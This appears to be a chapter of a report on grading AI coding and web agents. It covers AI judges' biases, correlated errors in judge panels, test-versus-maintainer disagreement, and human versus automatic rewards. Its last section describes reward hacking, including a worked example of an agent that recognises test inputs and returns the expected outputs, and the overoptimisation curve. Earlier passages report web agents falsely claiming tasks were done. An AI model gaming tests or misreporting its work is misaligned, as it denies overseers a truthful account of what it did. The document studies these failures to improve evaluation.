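*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but also the strongest order bias. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, it chose the correct answer only 64.5% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

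The same study shows where judges improved between 2024 and 2026:

| Judge | Released | Agreement with people's preferences (MT-Bench) | Correct choices (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |

Newer AI judges are much better than older ones at recognising a correct answer but hardly better at predicting what people prefer. People disagree with each other, which probably limits how well any judge can predict their preferences. A firm that tested its judge only against people's preferences would see almost no difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6.

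Norman and colleagues also report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap between these and the percentages to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, so ties probably account for much of the gap. The researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, which may do better with it on.

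AI judges differ in strictness, as people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges graded essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient gave 30 points more than people on average, and the strictest gave 189 fewer. Judges also compressed the scale, averaging 62 points more than people on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 fewer on the strongest fifth. Errors in the human grades would produce some of this compression, because the essays with the highest grades include some that people overrated.

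Because of these differences, the firm can't compare grades from before and after a change of judge. Suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the firm should regularly regrade some old patches, as it would with a human reviewer.

### Order of presentation

The firm tests for order bias by showing the judge the same two patches in both orders. Suppose the judge marks how strongly it prefers the first patch shown, from −2 to +2. The mark is $q + b$ when patch A comes first and $-q + b$ when it comes second, where $q$ is the judge's real preference for A and $b$ is its bias towards the first position. If the two marks are +1 and 0, then $b$ is their average, 0.5, and $q$ is half their difference, also 0.5.

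Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used this method on three judges. Nemotron 3 Nano leaned towards the first position by 0.89 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned towards the second by about 0.33. In small tournaments run without swapping the order, Nemotron chose the first-listed of four candidates 67.5% of the time, although the list order was almost unrelated to quality.

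An easier test for position bias is to show the judge two identical answers, but this misses much of the bias that appears when the answers differ. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, Qwen called identical answers a tie 99.6% of the time but still favoured the second position when the answers differed. Soumik's conclusion that order no longer matters much is based on the identical-answer test, which found almost no bias in five judges.

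Other recent results vary widely. Norman and colleagues measured bias as the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won 69% of the time. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts in an average of 31% of cases across eight judges, and in 24% for the most consistent judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on long pieces of writing 78.7% of the time. Results also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in the study by Norman and colleagues. On summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 comparisons in which it chose whichever answer came second in both orders, and one in which it chose whichever came first.

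Running every comparison in both orders cancels the bias, but it doubles the cost. It also loses information, because the firm has to record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, even if one patch was better.

### Length and formatting

Padding an answer can reveal length bias in an AI judge, as it can in a person. Soumik tested judges on 50 pairs in which the padded answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Another test compared answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. The table shows these scores alongside the order bias that Norman and colleagues found in the same judges.

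| Judge | Order bias | Preference for padding | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least order bias of all 21 judges, but here it had the strongest preference for formatting and nearly the strongest for padding. A judge that does well on one test may therefore do badly on another. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, so the judges' preference for formatting is much stronger than any gain in readability would justify.

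Norman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about length. For all 21 judges, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011. But the study used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a preference for padding could go unnoticed. Soumik's test isolates length better, but it used only 50 pairs, and its small negative scores may be due to chance.

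### Preference for related models

An AI judge may give its own model family high grades because it favours that family or because the answers are good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated these explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They had four families of open models judge their own and one another's answers, counting a win as 1 and a tie as ½. Answers by Qwen models averaged 0.620 with the Qwen judge and 0.544 with the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

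Comparing how one judge treats different model families can be misleading because the quality of their answers differs. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. The Yi judge seemed unbiased because Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid a 7.6-point preference for its own family.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The models in this study were fairly old, but *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also showed modest leniency towards their own families.

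Models still favor their own outputs even when a program can check the right answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked AI judges whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program it had written as one written by an unrelated model. Such errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program is likely to misunderstand it again when checking one, so the errors probably have little to do with taste.

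If all twenty of the firm's variants use the same underlying model, this bias may raise all their grades about equally. If half use Claude and half use GPT, a judge from either family would favour one half, so the firm should choose a judge from a third family.

### Scores that bunch

AI judges use few of the 101 grades on a scale from 0 to 100. Gondara and colleagues measured this by the chance that two randomly chosen responses get the same grade. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash the chance was 14.3%, the same as if the judge used 7 grades equally often (1/0.143 ≈ 7). By this measure, their three judges used the equivalent of 7 to 10 grades on the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 on a 1–5 scale.

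AI judges' scores cluster at different points on the scale, depending on the judge and the task. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge gave the top mark in 78.9% of evaluations on a five-point scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5. Other judges rarely give high scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), people put 25.4% of their ratings in the top two levels, while no judge in one group of five put more than 9.3% there for any trait.

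An AI judge that gives many responses the same grade can look more accurate than it is if ties count as correct. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested whether judges gave a preferred response a higher grade than a rejected one on a five-point scale. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 50.1% of the time, or 92.6% if ties counted as correct.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, so ties waste attempts during training. When ratings are used to select the best response, a tie for the top score means choosing at random. Gondara and colleagues found such ties on 77–78% of prompts when the rater gave an accept-or-reject verdict, compared with 40–47% when it used a 0–100 scale. However, they could not detect a consistent difference between models trained on the responses selected using each format.

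### Why ten judges can be worth two

The firm could ask ten judges and average their grades. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two judges correlate at $r$. The variance of the average error of $m$ judges is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)r\bigr)$$

With $n$ fully independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

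$$n = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.4 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2, independent judges. A hundred are worth 2.46, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.4 = 2.5. Ten copies of one judge that always make the same errors have a correlation of 1 and are worth one judge.

| Panel | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|
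| 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the second from *SynthAVE* (2026), and the last two from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

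AI judges may share errors because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, but the evidence doesn't settle the cause. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the correlation between judges' errors, and that asking judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

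Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli also estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the same tasks. This suggests that a human panel gains more from each added member than an AI panel does, although the comparison favours people because the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer.

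Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make two agents look different when they aren't. If ten judges each compare two variants on 100 bugs, the firm has 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as independent made a difference look statistically significant in up to 28% of samples where the correct test did not.

### Where mixed panels, rubrics and tools help

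Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones. This made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, because the weaker models made different errors, but they also made more of them. On one dataset the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves reached 93.3%. On another dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

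A panel may not beat its best member. Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one task and was 2.5 to 6.5 points behind on two others, and giving better judges more weight barely helped. But the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. A firm can identify its best judge only by checking all of them against trusted answers, so a panel is a reasonable choice for a firm that has no such answers. Mixed panels also reduce self-preference, though Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families didn't remove it.

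Rubrics have a mixed record too. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked criteria than when they compared two answers, but no clear improvement over asking for a single grade. When Soumik combined a rubric with written reasoning and swapped the order of the answers, agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise significantly for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Written reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so the rubric may have contributed little.

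Tools help most when the judge can't reliably work out the answer by reasoning alone. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that runs Python to check solutions to mathematics problems. Given 128 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, it picked a correct one for 79.0% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model of the same size that reasoned without tools. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, it scored 93.3%, while a reward model that rates individual steps scored 95.4%. The tool-using judge had also received extra training in checking solutions, so the gain may not be entirely due to tools.

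Yu describes an experiment in which AI judges rated agents' work on 55 software development tasks. In one comparison, a judge that could inspect the agent's intermediate steps disagreed with the majority of human raters 0.3% of the time, while an ordinary judge disagreed 31% of the time. The experiment needs repeating because the gap is so large and the tasks so few, but it makes sense that a judge does better when it can open the files than when it sees only the final output.

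### Cost and speed

In Soumik's study, each judgement cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, including a second call with the order swapped. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 per pair, roughly 50 times the Claude cost and several hundred times the Gemini cost, though the tasks were not identical. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers.

At Soumik's prices, judging the firm's 10,000 daily patches would cost $10 to $150, although long patches and judges that use tools would cost more. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each patch would need 833 hours, or more than a hundred people working for a day. Judge models can grade many patches at once, so the firm could have the results in time for the next round of training. A panel of ten judges loses much of the cost advantage, since it costs about ten times as much as one judge and may provide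 only as much information as two or three independent judges.

The firm still needs grades from human experts to find out how wrong its AI judge is. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. If comparing two variants precisely enough takes 1,000 expert grades without the judge, the firm would still need at least 500 with it, however many patches the judge grades.

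## Do ratings and performance measures agree, and which trains better agents?

A reviewer and a set of tests can disagree about the same patch, as they did about variant A's, which passed 36 of 40 tests but got a 2 out of 5. When researchers compared both signals on the same work, reviewers accepted much less of coding agents' work than the tests passed. For agents that use websites, experts instead found many successes that the automatic rules had marked as failures.

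### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, four software maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. Five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, which amounts to a two-grade rating.

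Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the same projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the rate at which maintainers would accept good patches, and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it.

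Together, the two gaps imply that, of all attempts, about 58% passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. Suppose that they accept a bad one with probability $f$, and that a share $c$ of the passing patches are as good as the human ones. Then, much as with an imperfect verifier,

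$$0.39 = 0.68\,c + f\,(1 - c)$$

With $f = 0$, $c$ is 0.57, and with $f = 0.1$ it is 0.50. METR's conclusion that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches holds in both cases. The adjustment also treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. If some of those patches had real faults, or the projects' standards had risen since, the adjustment overstates the agents' performance and the gap is closer to 35 points.

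METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, only that some came from people. They may have guessed, because AI code has a recognisable style and a maintainer could remember a patch the project had already accepted. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as usual, but without the automated checks that normally run on a new patch. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Maintainers saw the same task several times with different agents' patches, but this did not make their decisions detectably stricter or more lenient.

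The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor (for example, too wordy or against the project's conventions). Of these reasons, only poor code quality is partly a matter of taste. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem, according to the maintainers. So the disagreement came partly from gaps in the tests and partly from qualities the tests were not meant to measure.

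The adjusted gap was 18 points for the scikit-learn project and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the agents did worse there or the reviewer was strict.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such patches, and found that a valid patch had failed the tests on 1 of 27 tasks. The tasks weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could be as high as 19%. At that rate, maintainers would accept about 31% of all attempts, still far below the 58% that passed the tests. But the study was much better suited to finding bad patches that passed the tests than good ones that failed them.

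The agents also had only one attempt and, unlike human developers, could not respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and the newest model in the study is now a year old. The gap may therefore be a different size for current agents.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, found an even wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the human developers who had done the original work. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

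| Problem | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

The tests did well at what they were designed to measure, since the reviewers found a faulty main function in all 11 failing patches. But passing patches had nearly as many documentation and formatting problems as failing ones, so the test results were almost no help in predicting those problems. The reviewers estimated that a passing patch needed 26 more minutes of human work on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do the whole task. The study is good evidence of what kinds of fault tests miss, but weak evidence of how common those faults are, because it had only four passing patches, no human patches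 for comparison and no blinding.

### Web agents whose successes go unnoticed

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) found errors in the other direction among agents that shop, search and fill in forms on websites. For *AgentRewardBench*, they collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. Six experts judged whether each agent had achieved its goal. On a subset that a second expert also labelled, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared the experts' labels with the benchmarks' official rules and with the verdicts of 12 AI judges.

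The rules had a precision of 83.8% (the share of attempts they marked as successes that were real successes) and a recall of 55.9% (the share of real successes they found). GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The table applies these figures to a set of attempts that includes 100 real successes.

| Method | Real successes found | Failures passed as successes | Total reported |
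|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 83 | 36 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 90 | 50 | 140 |

One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave that answer in a full sentence would fail. The judges often erred by accepting the agent's account. When an agent told to buy a box of cereal only put it in the basket, the judge wrote that it had bought it. In another case, an agent claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated the claim.

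Lù and colleagues argue that precision matters most for training, because an agent that learns from recordings of supposed successes will also copy any failures among them. If the GPT-4o judge were used to select the recordings, 30% of them would be failures, compared with 16% if the rules were used. The rules would supply only slightly more than half as many recordings, but an agent can often adapt to a rule that is too strict about format, as in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. These figures are a poor guide to today's judges, which are much better than GPT-4o at recognising correct answers.

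The rules' errors also fell unevenly on the agents. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Qwen had 89% as many successes under the rules as under the experts' ratings, but Claude had only 56% as many. Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under both the rules and the judge, but 9 points lower under the experts' ratings. A firm that compared only the rules with the judge would have taken their agreement as confirmation that Qwen was better. The percentages are consistent with a set of 78 tasks, so Qwen's lead under the rules is about three tasks and may be due to chance.

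### Why the errors went in opposite directions

A unit test usually checks something that every good patch must do, such as accept 29 February in a leap year. A patch can do all of these things and still be unreadable, so unit tests tend to pass too many patches. An exact-match rule checks for only one of many forms of success. An agent that meets it has usually succeeded, but many agents that don't meet it have succeeded too, so the rule tends to fail too many agents. The same problem arises in code as well as on websites when a unit test insists on a function name the task never mentioned, and OpenAI's audits found many such tests.

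The people in the two studies also answered different questions. METR asked maintainers whether they would accept a patch, which covers style, documentation and the risk to other code. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent had achieved its goal, and asked separately about side effects and repeated actions. If METR had asked only whether the patch fixed the bug, the maintainers would have accepted more patches and the gap would have been smaller.

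A rating and a measurement can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Variant A's patch passed 36 tests and was also badly written. To find out whether either is wrong, the firm can send reviewers a random sample of passing patches and another of failing ones, and ask them separately whether each patch works and whether they would accept it.

Research on employees supports the same conclusion. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer et al., 1995) combined earlier studies that measured the same workers in both ways. The average correlation between the two kinds of measure was 0.39 after correction for measurement error. If both measures follow a bell curve, this means they agree on which of two workers is better about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was much closer when both measures covered the same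 aspect of the job, such as the quantity of work. A supervisor's overall rating also reflects things that sales figures leave out, and sales figures reflect things a worker can't control, such as the wealth of the district.

### Human judgements in place of the true score

When two signals disagree, the cleanest way to find out which would train a better agent is to train agents that differ only in their reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Some agents received the task's built-in reward, such as the game score. Others never saw it and learned from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of clips one to two seconds long, rather than on ratings.

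Most of the judges were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in reward. At the usual 3 to 5 seconds each, 700 comparisons take less than an hour. The results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human judgements beat the one trained on the score.

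The result in Enduro shows that an agent can learn more from a judgement than from an accurate measurement. The score rises when the player passes other cars, which an untrained agent almost never does by luck, so its reward gives it no information about how to improve. People preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing a car. Similarly, a reviewer can tell a coding agent that it has found the right file, even when its patch fails every test.

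Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on human judgments and others on the built-in reward, using the same learning algorithm and tasks for both. The built-in reward was available throughout training, while people judged less than 1% of their agent's behavior, which makes the robot results more impressive. But each result with human judges came from a single run, while the results for the built-in reward were averages of three to five runs, and one of the researchers did the judging on two of the robot tasks.

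They also tested whether the reward model would learn better from exact scores than from comparisons. Each score was the clip's true total reward, in effect a rating without any error. On the robot tasks, the model learned much better from comparisons, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) controlled the comparison more tightly. Their agents learned only from fixed sets of recordings, so every agent saw the same behaviour and only the rewards attached to it differed. The rewards came either from an expert-designed formula or from a reward model trained on comparisons by about 100 crowdworkers. The table shows average scores over three runs for two standard algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). A random policy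 scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Tasks | IQL, designed reward | IQL, crowd | CQL, designed reward | CQL, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running | 81.6 | 69.1 | 78.3 | 55.7 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 54.1 | 2.1 | 42.2 |

Yuan and colleagues call the crowd's results competitive, which is fair for the mazes, but agents trained on the crowd's comparisons did clearly worse than those trained with the designed reward at walking, hopping and running. The robot-hand result for CQL is weak evidence for human judgement, because the algorithm nearly always failed with the designed reward, even on expert recordings from which IQL learned well. The design of the reward model could matter more than the source of the reward. On one hopping task, IQL scored 97 with the designed reward, 87 with a simple reward model trained on the crowd's comparisons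 and 23 with a more elaborate model trained on the same data.

Their driving tasks had a somewhat more neutral measure, the share of journeys that ended in success. Neither group of agents trained on that share alone, since the designed reward combined eight factors. Across the three tasks, agents trained on crowd comparisons succeeded 71% of the time on average, and those trained on the designed reward 70%. The agents trained on crowd comparisons did much better on left turns (70% against 53%) but worse, by smaller margins, on the other two tasks.

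### Who chooses the yardstick?

In most of these results, the better agent was the one with the higher built-in reward or score. This favours agents trained on the same reward. White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues also scored their simulated agents this way. When an agent trained on human judgements matches or beats its rival on the reward the rival was trained on, as in Enduro, the result is strong evidence for the judgements. When it scores lower, it may have learned badly, or it may have learned something that people value but the reward doesn't capture.

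These experiments also asked people to judge progress towards a goal that the researchers had already written as a formula, so they show how well people can communicate a known objective. It is harder to test whether people's judgements would produce better agents where no good formula exists. Christiano and colleagues did train a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, but that task had no built-in reward for comparison.

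Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) avoided part of the problem by using two measures in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems in several ways. A program checked the final answers, and people checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each trained model.

| Training signal | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
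|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reward model trained on people's judgements of steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on correctness produced final answers almost as good as those from imitating people, and it needed only a few words of human labelling per problem instead of a full solution. But it produced worse reasoning, and nearly one in five of its correct answers contained a mistake along the way. The human checkers often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so it is uncertain how much worse the reasoning was.

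The fairest comparison between judgements and measurements is between the two reward models, because imitation isn't a rating. Both started from the model that had imitated human solutions, and both helped choose the final answer from 96 attempts. People's judgements of individual steps gave no visible advantage. The results differed by about three problems out of 1,319 for final answers, and by less than one solution out of 200 for reasoning.

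However, people had judged only 1,560 solutions, while a program could check 96 solutions to each of some 7,000 training problems. The reward model trained on people's judgements also started from the one trained on final answers, so the two models were bound to be similar. The experiment suggests that many automatic checks can replace a small number of human judgements, but it doesn't show which is more useful per label.

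More surprisingly, training on the scores of a reward model that had itself been trained on final answers worked better than training on the final answers directly. Uesato and colleagues started from a model that had seen only five human solutions, as examples in its prompt. Training it directly on correctness left faulty reasoning in 12.4% of correct answers, even when a reward model chose among the attempts. Training it on the reward model's scores cut that to 5.5% and reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 13.8%. The reward model had apparently learned to check the steps, perhaps because that was easier than working out the answer. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77%.

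Uesato and colleagues warn that reward models trained only on final answers may learn to recognize correct reasoning only in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. A coding agent can pass every test with a patch that repeats the same block in nine places, so a reward model trained only on test results is much less likely to learn what good code looks like.

### Recent software and social agents

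Developers of newer agents have mostly used whichever signal is easiest to get for the task, which in software is usually test results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes DeepSWE, a coding agent whose only reward was verified completion of the task, and which had leading results among open models on benchmarks like SWE-bench. It also describes Qwen3-Coder, which learned from running code in 20,000 environments at once. These systems show that test results can train strong coding agents, but not that ratings would have trained weaker ones. Benchmarks made of tests also would not reveal the faults that METR's maintainers found.

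*SWE-RM* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It added the score of a reward model, which reads the agent's work without running it, to the test results in order to distinguish attempts with the same test result. It reports that agents trained faster and performed better than with tests alone. This supports using judgements alongside tests but doesn't show that judgements could replace them.

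No program can check the result when agents negotiate or persuade, so AI judges supply the reward. In Sotopia, a simulated social world, two agents with private goals talk to each other. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) takes its main training signal from a language model that reads the conversation and scores how far an agent achieved its goal. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses a similar judge, which grades each agent from 0 to 10.

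On Sotopia, the standard measure of success favours training on ratings, because it is also a language model's score. *SocialRL* (2026) compares four methods of training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard Sotopia tasks, each against four opponents. The agent trained on ratings, using Sotopia-RL, had the highest average goal score, 5.09, compared with 4.68 for an agent trained to imitate example conversations. But its whole lead over the imitator came from one opponent, against which it scored 6.92 and the imitator 5.17. Against the other three, it averaged 4.48 and the imitator 4.51. Training on ratings therefore gave no general advantage, even on a measure that favours it.

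For a fairer comparison, the firm could train ten copies of one of its own agent variants on test results and ten on the reviewer's grades, with the same bugs, number of attempts and spending on feedback. It could then score all twenty with new tests and new reviewers to see how much each group had gained on the signal it trained on and lost on the other. The deciding measure should be one that neither group trained on, such as how often developers had to undo or rewrite a patch within three months.

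## How do agents exploit the errors in each signal?

A signal can rank an agent's ordinary work correctly and still train the agent badly. Training makes whatever scored well more common, so over thousands of attempts the agent drifts towards behaviour that the signal greatly overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent's score rises but its performance on the intended task stays the same or gets worse.

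Suppose the firm scores variant A's patches with ten tests. Before training, A does one of five things:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the error message | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| Fixes the most common case | 35% | 6 | 6 |
| Fixes the whole bug | 14.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

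The score ranks the first four behaviours correctly, and they make up 99.9% of attempts, so an engineer who checked the tests on a hundred patches would probably conclude that the tests were sound.

Suppose training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

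| Strength $\lambda$ | Attempts that use the trick | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.1% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 26% | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 73% | 9.5 | 2.9 |

Moderate training helps by making complete fixes much more common. With further training, the agent ends up worse than it was at the start, but a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress because the score keeps rising. In a population of twenty variants, only one has to find a way to exploit the score's errors, since selecting agents by score will then spread it.

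### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

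They tried two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, involves no learning: the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks its favourite. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the log ratio that KTO uses. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

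$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. Both values depend on the method. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. Picking the best of about 6 responses then gains 0.75, and the best of about 147 gains 1.00, the maximum. With 22,000 responses, the gain falls back to 0.75. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to $n$ = 60,000.

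Random error alone can't produce the fall. If a grade is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a patch graded 2 points above average is expected to be better than average by 2 times the reliability. With a reliability of 0.44, that is about 0.9 points. The grade overstates the improvement, but a higher grade still means a better patch on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length well after extra length stops helping.

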